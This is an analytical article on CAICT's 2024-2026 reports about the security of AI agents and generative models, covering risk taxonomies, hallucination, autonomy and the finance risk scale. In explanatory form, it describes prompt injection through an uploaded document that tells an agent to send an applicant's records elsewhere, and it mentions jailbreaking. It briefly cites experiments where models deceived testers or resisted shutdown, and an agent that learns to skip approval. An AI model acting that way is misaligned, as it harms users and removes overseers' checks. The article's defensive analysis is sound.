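# CAICT's research on the security of AI agents and generative models, 2024 to 2025

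## What is CAICT, and which of its reports deal with agents and generative models?

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute in Beijing under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It advises the government, tests products, helps draft technical standards and publishes reports for the country's technology companies. Since 2024, several of those reports have dealt with the risks of generative models, which produce text, images, sound or code on request, and of agents, which are AI systems that plan steps towards a goal and carry them out using software tools, with limited human direction. CAICT sets out its general approach to AI risk in two of the reports, *人工智能风险治理报告* (AI Risk Governance Report, 2024) and *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (AI Safety Governance Research Report 2025, published in January 2026). Both address companies that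 build or use AI, and neither is legally binding.

### Standing with the ministry and with companies

The academy dates from 1957, when it belonged to the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications. It moved to the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998 and to the present ministry in 2008, according to its member profile at the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance. In April 2025, the Chinese government submitted a paper to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The paper's abstract, which the ITU (2025) posted, describes CAICT as a think tank and research institute "directly under" the ministry. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a Stanford University reference on Chinese technology policy, also describes CAICT as subordinate to the ministry, and as an adviser to industry on standards and technical trials. The same profile appears in New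 America's *Profile* (2018), under a subheading that credits the academy with "significant regulatory roles".

GlobalAutoRegs' *China Academy of Information and Communication Technology*, an entry in a guide to vehicle regulation, lists the Cybersecurity Law among the laws to which CAICT has contributed. CAICT also serves the companies that such laws govern. In a profile at GSA, a trade body for mobile suppliers, it describes itself as both "a specialized think-tank for the government" and a platform for developing industry. The Car Connectivity Consortium's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)* notes that the academy runs a testing and certification business under the brand CTTL. It is unclear how much of CAICT's income comes from the state and how much from fees for such work.

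CAICT's reports are not legally binding. Chinese AI companies' legal duties come from laws and from ministerial rules such as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which require some providers to file their products with the authorities and assess their security. By CAICT's count, companies had filed 252 generative AI products and registered another 57 by November 2024.

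Firms are free to disregard CAICT's advice, but it carries weight, mainly because the institute also works on the standards. In the 2026 safety report, CAICT advises firms to build risk management into every stage of an AI system's life and cites an industry standard on that subject, which it took the lead in proposing. The ministry's committee for AI standards has the same project among its priorities for 2025. The list of priorities appears in CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026), the AI Industry Development Research Report (2025), and includes two planned standards for agents, one on their basic technical capabilities and one on services that use them. A company that follows the reports may therefore be preparing for requirements that customers or officials will later set, although the planned standards are not yet in force.

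In its December 2024 report, CAICT argues for governing AI through industry self-regulation as well as law. It says that legislation takes time, while an industry body can revise a guideline or a testing tool soon after a new problem appears. Open models, which anyone can download, cross borders, so a government may find rules for them easy to write but hard to enforce. Products also pass from firm to firm. A firm that adapts another firm's model cannot see everything inside it, and the original developer cannot see the finished product. CAICT takes this point from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. CAICT wants self-regulation to work alongside state supervision, not replace it.

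CAICT does much of its practical work through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), which brings together companies and research institutions. In December 2023 CAICT began organising a safety governance committee through the alliance, and in April 2024 it launched a safety benchmark there, a common set of test inputs and attacks for comparing models. The alliance also hosts the voluntary safety commitments of December 2024, which 22 companies had signed by January 2026.

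In the preface to its 2026 safety report, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, China Mobile and China Unicom, among others, for guidance and support. Several of these firms also supply the report's examples of good practice, so CAICT is not an outside auditor of the firms it writes about. The examples may be sound, but they show what companies report doing, and readers will need other evidence to judge whether the measures work. The report does not name a funder.

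### The terms that the reports use

In Chinese usage, a large model (大模型) is a large AI model trained on a broad body of data, such as the language model behind a chatbot or a model that generates images. By itself, it only answers prompts. CAICT and Peking University's *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a report on agents in government, says that the model contributes understanding and reasoning but cannot sense its surroundings or operate other systems. An agent adds components for planning, acting and taking in the results of its actions.

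The same report gives the example of a business that wants to widen the range of activities its registration allows. The agent finds the policies that apply, checks whether the business meets the conditions, fills in most of the application form and lists the documents required. CAICT and Peking University present this as the direction the technology is taking, not as a service already in general use. When the agent needs something outside the model, such as a record from a licence database, it makes a tool call. The model generates a request, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses the result to determine the next step.

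Developers used to build a separate connection for each system that a model had to reach. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the American AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, provides one common way to connect models to tools and data. CAICT lists OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the companies that support it. MCP makes agents much easier to build, but it also lets an agent reach many more systems, so a mistake or an attack can affect more of them.

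An attacker could exploit the agent in the registration example because a language model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text. Suppose someone uploads a document containing a hidden instruction for the agent to send the applicant's records to another address. If the agent follows it, this is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in what a model reads make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. Security specialists call the attack indirect when it arrives in a document or web page and direct when the attacker types it into the conversation. CAICT uses "prompt injection" for both. With a chatbot, the damage is often limited to a bad answer, but the agent in the example may already have sent the records.

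A guardrail is a filter or check around a model that blocks harmful inputs, outputs or actions while the model runs. Here it might scan the uploaded document, or hold back any transfer of records until an official confirms it. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. A red team might plant such a document before the service opens and watch what the agent does. In CAICT's December 2024 report, the red team tries out prompts and also searches source code and third-party software for flaws and back doors, while a second group, the blue team, defends the system.

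The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is hard to translate because it means both safety, the absence of accidental harm, and security, protection from attackers. Taibo's news item *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology releases Research Report* (2026) uses "Security" when it gives the 2026 report's title in English, though "Safety" would be just as correct. CAICT's web address for the companies' commitments contains both words, "security_and_safety". In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The two names are identical in a literal Chinese translation, and CAICT printed them in English when it described the change. When a Chinese author writes about the *anquan* of an agent, the subject may be an attacker who takes control of it or an agent that deletes the wrong files by accident, and readers can tell which only from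 the context.

### The reports in order of date

CAICT's core work on these subjects between 2024 and January 2026 consists of six texts, four of its own and two joint. One of the joint texts covers device agents, which run on or control a phone, computer, pair of glasses or car. AntTech's *Securing AI Agents on Devices by 2025* summarizes this text. AntTech is the technology channel of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company that was a partner in the work.

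| Date | Text | Publisher | Purpose | Space given to agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI Governance Blue Book | CAICT | Research on AI governance in general | – |
| December 2024 | AI Risk Governance Report | CAICT | A procedure for companies to identify, assess and respond to risks | A passing mention |
| July 2025 | Terminal Agent Security 2025 | CAICT with Shanghai AI Lab, Ant Group and the IIFAA, an authentication alliance | Risks of device agents and defences against them | The whole text |
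| December 2025 | Report on government agents | CAICT and Peking University | A survey of agents in public administration, with advice | The whole text |
| January 2026 | AI Safety Governance Research Report (2025) | CAICT | A safety framework for companies that develop, deploy or use AI | Scattered passages |
| January 2026 | AI Industry Development Research Report (2025) | CAICT | A survey of technology, applications, standards and policy | One section of about four pages, out of 67 |

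In the preface to the 2026 safety report, CAICT explains that it drew on the Blue Book and a 2021 white paper about trustworthy AI for the general requirements of governance, and on a 2022 safety framework and the December 2024 report for the problems that companies face. The newer texts therefore revise an existing scheme, much of which CAICT designed before agents were a common product.

In the December 2024 report, CAICT mentions agents as evidence that governance was having trouble keeping up with AI. It observes that language models made the great advances of the previous two years and that breakthroughs were now arriving in agents and robots. It then analyses the risks of models, data, software and their uses. The safety report, published a year later, opens with the shift from models that generate language to models that carry out tasks. It mentions flaws in the software developers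 use to build agents, guardrails for what an agent may do, and ways to verify an agent's identity. However, it has no chapter on agents, and its framework covers AI systems of every kind.

The industry report mostly discusses agents and safety separately. Its section on agents covers products, development tools and the protocols that connect agents to software and to one another. It confidently presents more autonomy as leading to more useful work, and says very little about what can go wrong. The safety chapter, some thirty pages later, mentions agents in only one item on attacks, about a leak of internal instructions from Manus, a general-purpose agent.

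The joint reports go further, and each covers one setting. CAICT and its partners presented Terminal Agent Security 2025 at the World AI Conference on 28 July 2025. AntTech says the report describes three lines of protection: making individual agents safe, making connections between agents trustworthy, and securing the device. Ant Group is a partner in the report and has a commercial interest in the subject, so AntTech's summary is a better guide to what the report proposes than to how well the proposals work.

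CAICT's Tai'er terminal laboratory produced the report on government agents with Peking University's centre for public policy research. A full chapter frankly discusses problems, from invented answers to the question of who is responsible when an agent makes a wrong decision. An annex collects 32 cases from Chinese cities, provinces and suppliers, but the organisations that submitted the cases also supplied the accounts of their success. CAICT and Peking University thank six companies for their help with the report, and four of them (Alipay, Epoint, Linewell and a China Telecom subsidiary) also submitted cases. The accuracy rates and savings in the annex deserve less trust than the chapter on problems, in which CAICT and Peking University argue against the market's easy enthusiasm.

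Some related reports partly cover the same subjects. In April 2025, China Telecom, CAICT and others issued a report on agents in government and business. CAICT and Peking University cite it for the figure that government accounted for 14% of agent applications in 2024. CAICT also worked with China's internet finance association on a report about the compliant use of large models in finance. In March 2026, CAICT published *新一代智能终端蓝皮书* (2026), a blue book on phones, computers, wearables, robots and cars with built-in AI, which also has 2025 in its title.

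## Which risks of generative models do the reports identify?

CAICT sorts AI risks by where they arise. Intrinsic risks lie in the AI system's own data, model, software or infrastructure. Derived risks arise when people use the system, and in the December 2024 report CAICT groups them by whether they harm individuals and organisations, society and the state, or all humanity. In the 2026 safety report, CAICT keeps both categories and adds newer problems to them, such as invented answers and emotional dependence on chatbots.

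### Intrinsic and derived risks

| Class | Part or level | An example from the December 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Data | X, the social network, says in its privacy policy that it may share users' information with third parties, who may train AI models on it |
| Intrinsic | Model | An attacker uses prompt injection or slightly altered inputs to get wrong or harmful answers |
| Intrinsic | Software | Flaws in open-source projects such as LocalAI and Lunary, some of which could let outsiders run code or steal information |
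| Intrinsic | Infrastructure | A back door in the computing equipment or networks behind a model's training |
| Derived | Individuals and organisations | A fraud in Hong Kong that used deepfakes, AI forgeries of real people, and involved HK$200 million |
| Derived | Society and state | An International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will affect 40% of jobs in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries |
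| Derived | All humanity | The energy use and carbon emissions of training large models |

These examples differ a good deal as evidence. The Hong Kong fraud happened, while the X example is a policy change that could lead to a leak. The job figures cover all jobs that AI will affect, not only those that will disappear, and CAICT expects new kinds of work to emerge. CAICT's introduction also cites the security company Qi An Xin for a 3,000% rise in deepfake fraud in 2023, but gives no starting number, so readers cannot tell how common the fraud had become.

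The division between intrinsic and derived risks does not always place a case in a single category. Suppose an attacker adds false records to the training data for a lender's credit model, linking one district with unpaid loans. Once in use, the model rejects sound applicants from that district. This is an intrinsic risk, because CAICT names bias as a result of poisoned or badly labelled data, but it is also a derived risk, because CAICT puts discrimination in that category. Both labels are correct, since one describes the cause and the other the harm, and CAICT does say that intrinsic risks extend into derived ones when people interact with AI.

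This is harder when companies divide up the work. In CAICT's 2024 procedure, the firm that supplies the technology looks after data and models, and the firm that builds the product monitors its performance in use. In this case, they need to share information, as CAICT asks them to, because the lender sees the refusals while the developer sees the data. In the 2026 safety report, CAICT concedes that a firm building on someone else's model can only add protections afterwards, such as guardrails, and cannot effectively prevent the intrinsic risks.

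CAICT has also changed how it divides intrinsic from derived risks. In 2024 it classed flaws in open-source software as intrinsic, but its 2026 safety report puts the software supply chain under derived risks. The report's example is Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, which by default left a network port open without checking who was connecting. This flaw resembles those CAICT called intrinsic in 2024, so a company's totals for each class of risk would not be comparable across the two reports.

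### Opaque models and polluted data

The first risk CAICT describes in its 2026 account is opacity. The largest models have hundreds of billions or more parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, and it is difficult to trace a bad answer to particular ones. This makes it hard for developers to find the source of a fault and for users to judge whether an answer is reliable. CAICT thinks the training data adds to the problem, because a model can absorb and then amplify the prejudice, private information and falsehoods in that data.

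As evidence, CAICT cites a finding from Tsinghua University that 46.6% of the Chinese vocabulary of GPT models is polluted. This percentage measures something much narrower than the share of rubbish in the Chinese that OpenAI's models learned.

A language model handles text in units called tokens, and its vocabulary is the full list of them. Developers usually build the list with an algorithm that repeatedly merges the neighbouring pieces of text that occur together most often in a large body of text, so a phrase that spam websites repeat many times can become a single token. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Chinese speakers label the Chinese tokens in the vocabulary that GPT-4o shares with several later OpenAI models. Among tokens with more than two Chinese characters, they found 773 polluted ones, or 46.6%.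 Of these, 459 concern online gambling and 219 adult content. The remaining 95 concern unofficial game servers and online video or are just odd, and some are as mild as "watch online".

The figure excludes shorter Chinese tokens and tokens in other languages. The full vocabulary has more than 188,000 tokens, so the 773 make up less than half a percent of it.

The total behind the percentage is uncertain. If 773 tokens are 46.6%, there must be about 1,660 tokens of that length. But Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that there are more than 3,500, and a picture of their labelling tool shows 923, along with 2,618 tokens of exactly two characters. Their abstract instead gives "more than 23%" for pornography and gambling. That figure seems to come from a set of 3,920 labelled tokens, in which all the polluted categories together make up 23%, and pornography and gambling alone about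 20%.

Estimates of the share of polluted training text are far lower. Zhang and colleagues used the vocabulary position of one token, the Chinese name of a Japanese adult-film actress, to estimate that related web pages make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into a public dataset at that rate and built a new vocabulary from it, the name's position was close to its position in OpenAI's vocabulary. They also tested their general method on mC4, a public collection of web text, and estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, against a true value of 2.14%. They cannot check the GPT-4o estimate because OpenAI keeps its training data secret.

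The pollution affects how well models handle these tokens. GPT-4o correctly explained 88% of normal Chinese tokens but only 44% of polluted ones, which it often failed to repeat. GPT-4-turbo, an older model whose vocabulary contains none of the polluted tokens, explained 72% of the same phrases and repeated all of them. CAICT cites the study in a passage about illegal and harmful output, but the experiment mostly found confused output, although the newer models tended to answer one spam phrase with others.

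CAICT is right that the problem reached GPT-5, as Zhang and colleagues note in the conference version of their paper. But it is wrong to include the whole GPT series, since the team found no such tokens in GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. CAICT also omits the rates for Chinese models in the same comparison (1.00% for Alibaba's Qwen and 0.17% for DeepSeek). People labelled OpenAI's tokens and software labelled the rest, so small differences mean little, but the gap between OpenAI and these two is very large.

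Others had noticed the spam earlier. In Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem*, a journalist reports that more than 90 of GPT-4o's 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam websites. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* analyzes a model that OpenAI released for download and concludes that GPT-5 was trained on phrases from adult websites. One commenter objected that its measure, based on the size of the numbers that represent each token inside the model, mixes too many factors to be conclusive.

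### How often do models hallucinate?

A hallucination is output that sounds plausible but conflicts with the facts or with what the user supplied. CAICT and Alibaba Cloud listed hallucination among the new risks in their joint *大模型安全研究报告* (Foundation Model Safety Research Report, 2024). In CAICT's own tests, published in the 2026 safety report, language models hallucinated in more than 10% of outputs, and multimodal models, which combine text with images or sound, in more than 30%.

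In the report, CAICT does not give the questions, sample size or scoring rules for these tests, or name the models. It recommends that developers compare answers with reliable sources and check them against the user's request and the earlier conversation, but it does not say how much its own figures depend on either method. The figures also do not show that multimodal models are three times worse, because the two groups may have been given quite different tasks.

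Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, found slightly more detail in a slide version of the report. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, he notes that all fifteen models in the results had rates above 10% and that the rates varied widely. CAICT had also devoted a May 2025 benchmark update entirely to hallucination, but the safety report does not link its figures to that update.

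The missing details matter because hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions. In October 2025, researchers at Alibaba said that many models scored close to zero on existing tests of hallucination in translation, which hid their weaknesses, according to Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*. Other groups that test models in Chinese have explained more of what they do. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of short factual questions about subjects such as law, policy and ethics. HKU Business School's *Hallucination* sets out the types of question used in a University of Hong Kong test and prints sample prompts with a correct answer and a hallucinated one. Readers can use these to judge whether the test resembles the work a model will do.

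Even a well-documented rate of invented details measures only part of the risk. At a panel held by the Global Times newspaper's research institute in 2025, Zhu Xufeng of Tsinghua University argued that the harm depends on how the model is used. An invented detail in idle chat may not matter. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law recalled an American court case in which lawyers cited six precedents that ChatGPT had made up.

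### Does creative ability bring more hallucination?

CAICT claims that hallucination rises with creative ability. It says that models that make breakthroughs in creative tasks, in which it includes mathematical reasoning and writing code, often become less factually accurate. It reasons that hallucination is hard to eradicate because models create by finding patterns in data and generating likely continuations, without real understanding.

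Shi Lin of CAICT explained at the 2025 panel why models hallucinate. A model repeatedly chooses the most probable next word. If it chooses a wrong one, it cannot detect or correct the mistake, so the error grows. Shi concluded that developers can reduce hallucination in current models but cannot eliminate it. Another panellist said that creativity requires some freedom to invent.

This is a reasonable explanation of why hallucination persists, but not of why the rate should rise as models improve, since weaker models produce text in the same way. CAICT presents no series of tests that shows such a rise. Its results offer some indirect support for one, because all fifteen models still had rates above 10% in the slides for the 2026 report, after years of rapid progress. The Tsinghua study does not add support. GPT-4.1 explained only 46% of the polluted phrases, far fewer than the older GPT-4-turbo,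 but Zhang and colleagues attribute that decline to the vocabulary and the training data, which have nothing to do with creativity.

The Hong Kong results, however, suggest that stronger reasoning does not generally lead to more hallucination. In *警惕 AI“信口开河”* (Beware of AI Talking Nonsense), Jiang, Lu and colleagues compared how well 37 Chinese and American models avoided hallucination. The university announced the results in September 2025 in *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*. GPT-5 came first in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and second in its automatic mode. Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus models followed. These top-ranked models were among the most capable systems of their time. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro ranked highest among the Chinese models, some way behind them.

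The ranking is evidence against CAICT's claim as a general rule, but it is not conclusive, because the companies also trained their models differently and Jiang and colleagues did not measure creativity. It is easier to accept the narrower claim that the same freedom to invent which helps a model write fiction is a liability in a legal brief. A company should test how much a model makes up in its own setting, and has no good reason to assume that a model that reasons better will make up more.

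### New biases and easier attacks

CAICT also expects new biases when models combine text with images or sound. These kinds of data have different statistical patterns, and a model may give one too much weight or match them up badly. CAICT gives no example or measurement. As an illustration, a model that processes insurance claims might assess a written account and a photograph fairly on their own, but give the photograph too much weight when they disagree. A tester who checked only the text would miss the fault. The word CAICT uses, *piancha* (偏差), can mean any systematic error, so the problem is wider than prejudice against a group of people.

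CAICT also warns that attacking AI has become easier than defending it. Ordinary users can now try to talk a model out of its safety rules in plain language (jailbreaking), and engineers can automate the search for inputs that work. Defenders have to protect the data, the model and the development process separately rather than behind a single barrier. CAICT adds that models are becoming less predictable as they grow, and cites experiments in which some models deceived their testers or resisted being shut down.

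The argument about attackers is plausible, but CAICT provides no figures over time to show that the balance has shifted. CAICT's slide version reports that KawaiiGPT and other black-market tools spread on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2025, and that users could install them in under five minutes. However, ChinAI cites an analysis that found KawaiiGPT helpful to low-level hackers but technically unimpressive. Easy access increases the number of possible attackers without necessarily making each of them very dangerous.

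### Harm to people and society

In its 2026 safety report, CAICT changes its levels of social harm to the individual, the group and society. It drops "all humanity" from the list, although it discusses superintelligence and weapons elsewhere in the report.

For individuals, CAICT warns that chatbots can detect users' emotional needs and keep them talking until they withdraw from real relationships or accept harmful advice. It cites an August 2025 lawsuit in which an American couple alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son to kill himself, and notes that OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards may fail in deep conversations. CAICT gives no figure for how many users become dependent, and a single disputed case cannot establish one. Chinese regulators have nevertheless drafted rules for services that imitate human companions.

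The example for groups is a collective lawsuit against Workday, an American company whose software helps employers choose staff. The suit alleges that the company's AI tool rejected applicants over 40, sometimes within moments. This too is an allegation, but it shows how the hard case of the poisoned data might look to applicants, who see only a rejection and cannot tell whether the cause was old hiring records, the model or the employer's settings.

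Among the risks to society, CAICT worries most about false content, including fake popular science, that people can now produce cheaply and in bulk. It cites the news platform Jinri Toutiao, which blocked more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI content in 2024 and penalised more than 7.81 million repetitive posts, which were not necessarily AI-generated. Both figures count only what the platform caught, so they depend on how thoroughly it searched.

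Some of this material does no direct harm. Shi Lin of CAICT mentioned videos of Lin Daiyu, the frail heroine of a classic Chinese novel, pulling up a willow tree, a feat performed by a strongman in another book. Shi worried that a generation could grow up with a distorted idea of such things. Invented content could also harm future models, because developers collect training data from the internet and may include what earlier models made up. Under CAICT's classification, a derived harm would then become an intrinsic risk.

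## What do the reports mean by an agent, and how do they grade its autonomy?

In all the reports, an agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. The reports differ on how much an agent may do without a person, and they use "autonomy" for several kinds of independence, though a product can have one kind without the others. The only graded scale comes from finance and combines an agent's autonomy with the risk of its use, but the safety report does not define the levels.

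### Three descriptions of an agent

CAICT's 2026 safety report has the shortest description. It says that agents join perception, decision and action in a loop, which turns a model from a "language generator" into a "task performer". The sentence is part of a survey of the year's advances, and CAICT probably did not intend it as a definition. The description would fit a program in which a language model reads each incoming email and a fixed rule files it in a folder.

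CAICT's industry report, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), distinguishes agents from conventional software. Conventional software turns the best practice in a field into a standard procedure, so it does a specified task in a specified way but is not very flexible. An agent plans as it goes and calls tools when it needs them, so the procedure can differ from one request to the next. CAICT also expects agents to detect what users need instead of waiting for a command.

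This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In the same section, CAICT lists tools for building agents. In several of them, including ByteDance's Coze and Baidu's AgentBuilder, the user drags steps into a workflow, so a product sold as an agent may still follow a fixed procedure. CAICT also describes Grok 4 Heavy, from the American company xAI, as four agents thinking in parallel, which need not involve any action outside the model.

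CAICT's report on government agents, *政务智能体发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025), gives the fullest definition. It describes an agent as something that senses its environment, forms a judgement and acts to reach a goal. An agent works without outside intervention, exchanges information with its surroundings, responds quickly to changes and adjusts its behaviour through experience. A government agent is one built into public administration that decides independently, calls tools and carries out tasks. The report traces the concept to Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, although Minsky's agents were small processes inside a mind, none of which could think by itself.

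CAICT's history of agents does not quite fit the definition. The earliest agents followed preset rules and could not learn, so they lacked one of the four traits and would count as ordinary software in the industry report. Today's government agents also still follow many fixed procedures. A "rules engine" checks each application against policy and the department's powers, then selects the approval route. This is an advantage for business licences, because applicants with the same papers should get the same treatment.

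Loose definitions make it hard to count agents. CAICT cites a McKinsey survey in which 23% of organisations had deployed agents and another 39% were experimenting with them. Those figures could be much lower if respondents didn't count fixed workflows as agents.

### What autonomy covers

An agent can be autonomous in choosing its steps, choosing its tools, acting without approval, or learning from experience. The reports treat these forms of autonomy differently.

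| Report | Steps | Tools | Acting without approval | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report | Implied by "decision" | Not part of the description | Cites a product that makes users confirm key actions | A matter for the distant future |
| Industry report | The agent plans as it goes | The agent calls them as needed | Agents carry out tasks "autonomously", with no stated limit | Already under way in some systems |
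| Report on government agents | The agent plans, within official rules | The agent uses a registered set | Only within the rules and its authorisation | Part of the definition |

Suppose a woman asks a travel assistant to get her to a meeting in Shanghai on Tuesday for under 1,500 yuan. A simple assistant might always search for trains and buy the cheapest ticket that gets her there on time. It doesn't choose its own steps or tools, but it spends her money without asking.

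A more flexible assistant checks her calendar, compares trains with flights, finds that the morning trains are full and looks for a hotel for Monday night. Then it waits for her to approve the booking. It plans far more freely than the simple assistant but cannot spend money by itself. If its developer restricted it to a single booking site, it would choose its steps but not its tools. Either assistant could also learn, for example by remembering that she turned down a 6 a.m. departure last month.

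Neither a simple assistant that can buy tickets nor a flexible one that can plan but not pay is clearly more autonomous. If both misread the date, the simple one buys the wrong ticket, while the flexible one wastes a few minutes. A company deciding where to put its controls should therefore consider first whether an assistant can pay, and then how freely it plans. The combination matters most, because an assistant that plans freely and also pays can lose money in ways its developer did not foresee.

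The definition of a government agent includes "independent decision", but CAICT and Peking University allow the agent less independence than this suggests. It may decide automatically where the rules, the limits of compliance and its authorisation are clear, such as when checking documents or starting an approval procedure. They expect its role to grow from a "semi-autonomous" assistant that needs human intervention to a "domain expert" that completes complex tasks in its field by itself. But the domain expert they describe in tax and social security helps front-line staff by warning of risks and checking applications in advance. They do not say when an official could stop checking its work.

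The trend towards autonomy is still prominent in CAICT's *企业级智能体技术与应用研究报告（2026年）* (2026), a report on company agents published in June 2026 with the Chinese security firm 360. According to the foreword, autonomous decision-making is one of the marked features of these agents, which are changing from efficiency aids into the "core engine" of a business. The foreword does not specify which decisions they make alone.

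### The finance scale

In the safety report, CAICT describes a graded scale for only one industry, finance. The scale has four levels of autonomy, L1 to L4, which reflect how far people take part in the work. It also grades the risk of each use, which depends on factors such as its connection to customers' money or the institution's own money and the possible shock to the market. The uses range from investment, credit control and insurance claims to customer service, marketing material and computer code.

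The scheme comes from 金融大模型合规应用研究报告, CAICT's joint report with China's internet finance association. In the safety report, CAICT does not define the four levels or give the risk grade of any use. L4 is presumably the most autonomous, but a bank could not tell from this summary whether a model that prepares a payment and waits for an employee to approve it belongs at L2 or L3. The labels resemble those for self-driving cars, but published standards for cars set out what the driver must still do at each level.

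Two examples from the same chapter show how the grid could work, although CAICT does not place them on it. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China has developed a model that assesses companies' credit risk for its account managers, loan reviewers and risk officers. The risk is high because the bank's money is at stake. But staff use the model and presumably make the decision, so its autonomy is towards the low end.

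The other example is customer service, for which Postal Savings Bank of China has built filters against improper answers. A chatbot that only answers questions moves no money, so its risk is lower. It probably replies without an employee checking each answer, which would make it more autonomous than the credit model. The riskier use would then have the less autonomous system, a sensible arrangement that couldn't be recorded on a single scale for both risk and autonomy.

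If the bank lets the chatbot reverse card charges, the chatbot can do more without approval and customers' money is involved, so it moves up on both dimensions. The risk of a use depends partly on what the system can do, so the bank would have to grade the chatbot again whenever it added a tool.

The risk factors that CAICT names also all concern money and markets. If a biased model rejects a creditworthy loan applicant, no money leaves the applicant's account, and the bank may hardly notice. The list of factors is open-ended, so the full scheme may cover this kind of harm, but a company working only from the summary could easily miss it.

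### What the FangSheng tests show

FangSheng (方升) is CAICT's benchmark system for measuring what AI can do. It began with large models and now also covers agents and robots. In the industry report, CAICT says FangSheng's results show that agents can complete more complex tasks than large models can, and that agents are becoming more autonomous. A chart includes both agents and models, but the accompanying text gives no scores and does not describe the tasks. The text therefore supports the direction of these claims without showing how large the differences are.

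An agent can be expected to have some advantage over a model alone. If a task requires today's exchange rate, a model without a search tool cannot do it, while an agent built on the same model can. This is evidence for the value of tools, but weaker evidence for the value of autonomy, because a fixed workflow with a search step would also succeed.

Agents and models are also becoming harder to compare. CAICT observes that developers now build agent abilities into the models themselves, and cites GLM-4.5, in which the Chinese company Zhipu AI combined reasoning, coding and agent functions. The results of a test comparing agents with models therefore depend heavily on which functions the testers switch off.

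Another FangSheng chart is more useful here because it sorts abilities by their current level and how quickly they are improving. It shows planning and decision-making as fairly weak but improving quickly, and autonomous learning as weak and improving slowly. Deep research, in which an agent gathers and combines information over many steps, is among the strengths. If these results carry over to the travel assistant, it will soon plan trips much better, but its ability to learn from past trips will improve more slowly.

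CAICT acknowledges that most benchmarks still work like examinations and that research on testing in changing environments has only just begun. Since agents are supposed to cope well with change, a high score is weak evidence that a company can safely remove a human approval step.

### Learning from experience

Despite weak results, CAICT welcomes systems that improve themselves. In the first chapter of the industry report, it describes a fundamental shift from an "era of human data" to an "era of experience". Developers used to rely on fixed, human-labelled data. Now a model can also attempt a task, observe the result and adjust, and CAICT expects models to find some solutions that go beyond the original training data.

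CAICT cites Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine as successful examples of learning by trial and error in a real environment. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and the next round builds on the better versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests the results in a similar way. Calling this a "real environment" is generous, since both systems depend on tests that can score a result automatically. Other agents may lack such feedback; a travel assistant, for example, may never find out whether its user regretted the choice of hotel.

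CAICT names learning without an outside reward as a central problem for such systems. It points to Meta's "early experience" method, which uses the results of an agent's own actions as training material. It also mentions ReasoningBank and other memory systems, which extract useful points from past runs and store them for later.

These methods change different parts of an agent, which affects how easily a company can remove something harmful the agent has learned. Meta's method changes the model's parameters, the Darwin Gödel Machine changes the software around the model, and a memory system may change only a collection of notes. A company can find and delete a harmful note or return to an earlier version of the software, but removing one lesson from billions of parameters is much harder.

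CAICT is far more cautious in the safety report, published the same month. It warns that theory cannot predict which new abilities will emerge as models grow, and that training cannot precisely control their limits. It expects systems that adapt by themselves and develop their own strategies only in the distant future, and expects them to bring both a leap in productivity and fundamental, disruptive risks. In the industry report, however, CAICT says that early forms of self-improvement already exist, and it welcomes them as an advance.

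The two accounts are partly compatible. A program that improves its score on a coding test is very different from an independent actor with its own strategies, and the FangSheng results also suggest that autonomous learning is immature. The industry report also contains warnings about models that copy themselves or resist being shut down, but CAICT does not connect them with its praise for self-improvement some 45 pages earlier.

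Even if the distant risks never arrive, agents that learn pose a practical problem for risk assessment. In the safety report, CAICT advises companies to test a system before release and to reassess its risks when it changes significantly, but an agent that learns may change a little every day. Suppose the travel assistant has permission to pay but normally asks first. It learns that its user has approved every hotel under 600 yuan and starts to book such hotels without asking. No single booking looks like a significant change, but the user has lost a check that was there when the company tested the product.

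CAICT does not say in either report how much an agent may learn before a company must assess it again. For the travel assistant, at least, the company can take the simple precaution of putting the approval rule in software that the agent cannot alter. The agent can then learn which hotels to suggest without changing when it must ask for approval.

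## What new dangers do tools and permissions bring?

At a product launch, the Chinese phone maker Honor showed its assistant ordering 2,000 cups of coffee in response to a single sentence. CAICT cites the demonstration in its blue book on smart devices as a sign of how agents will change the use of apps. The demonstration also illustrates what can go wrong, because an agent that misread 20 cups as 2,000 could place the order and pay for it, while a chatbot would only show the user the wrong number.

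The model behind a chatbot or an agent only produces text. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's output, but an agent's software carries out the model's output using the agent's permissions, such as the right to open a folder, send messages or spend from an account. The damage from a wrong output therefore depends largely on what the agent is allowed to do.

Permissions also make an agent worth attacking. Researchers at 360 and Tsinghua University write in *智能体安全实践报告* (Agent Security Practice Report, 2025) that most agent systems treat the model's output as trustworthy and pass it to tools without an effective check. Someone who can influence the output can then use the agent's permissions without having any of their own.

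### Frameworks that trust local requests

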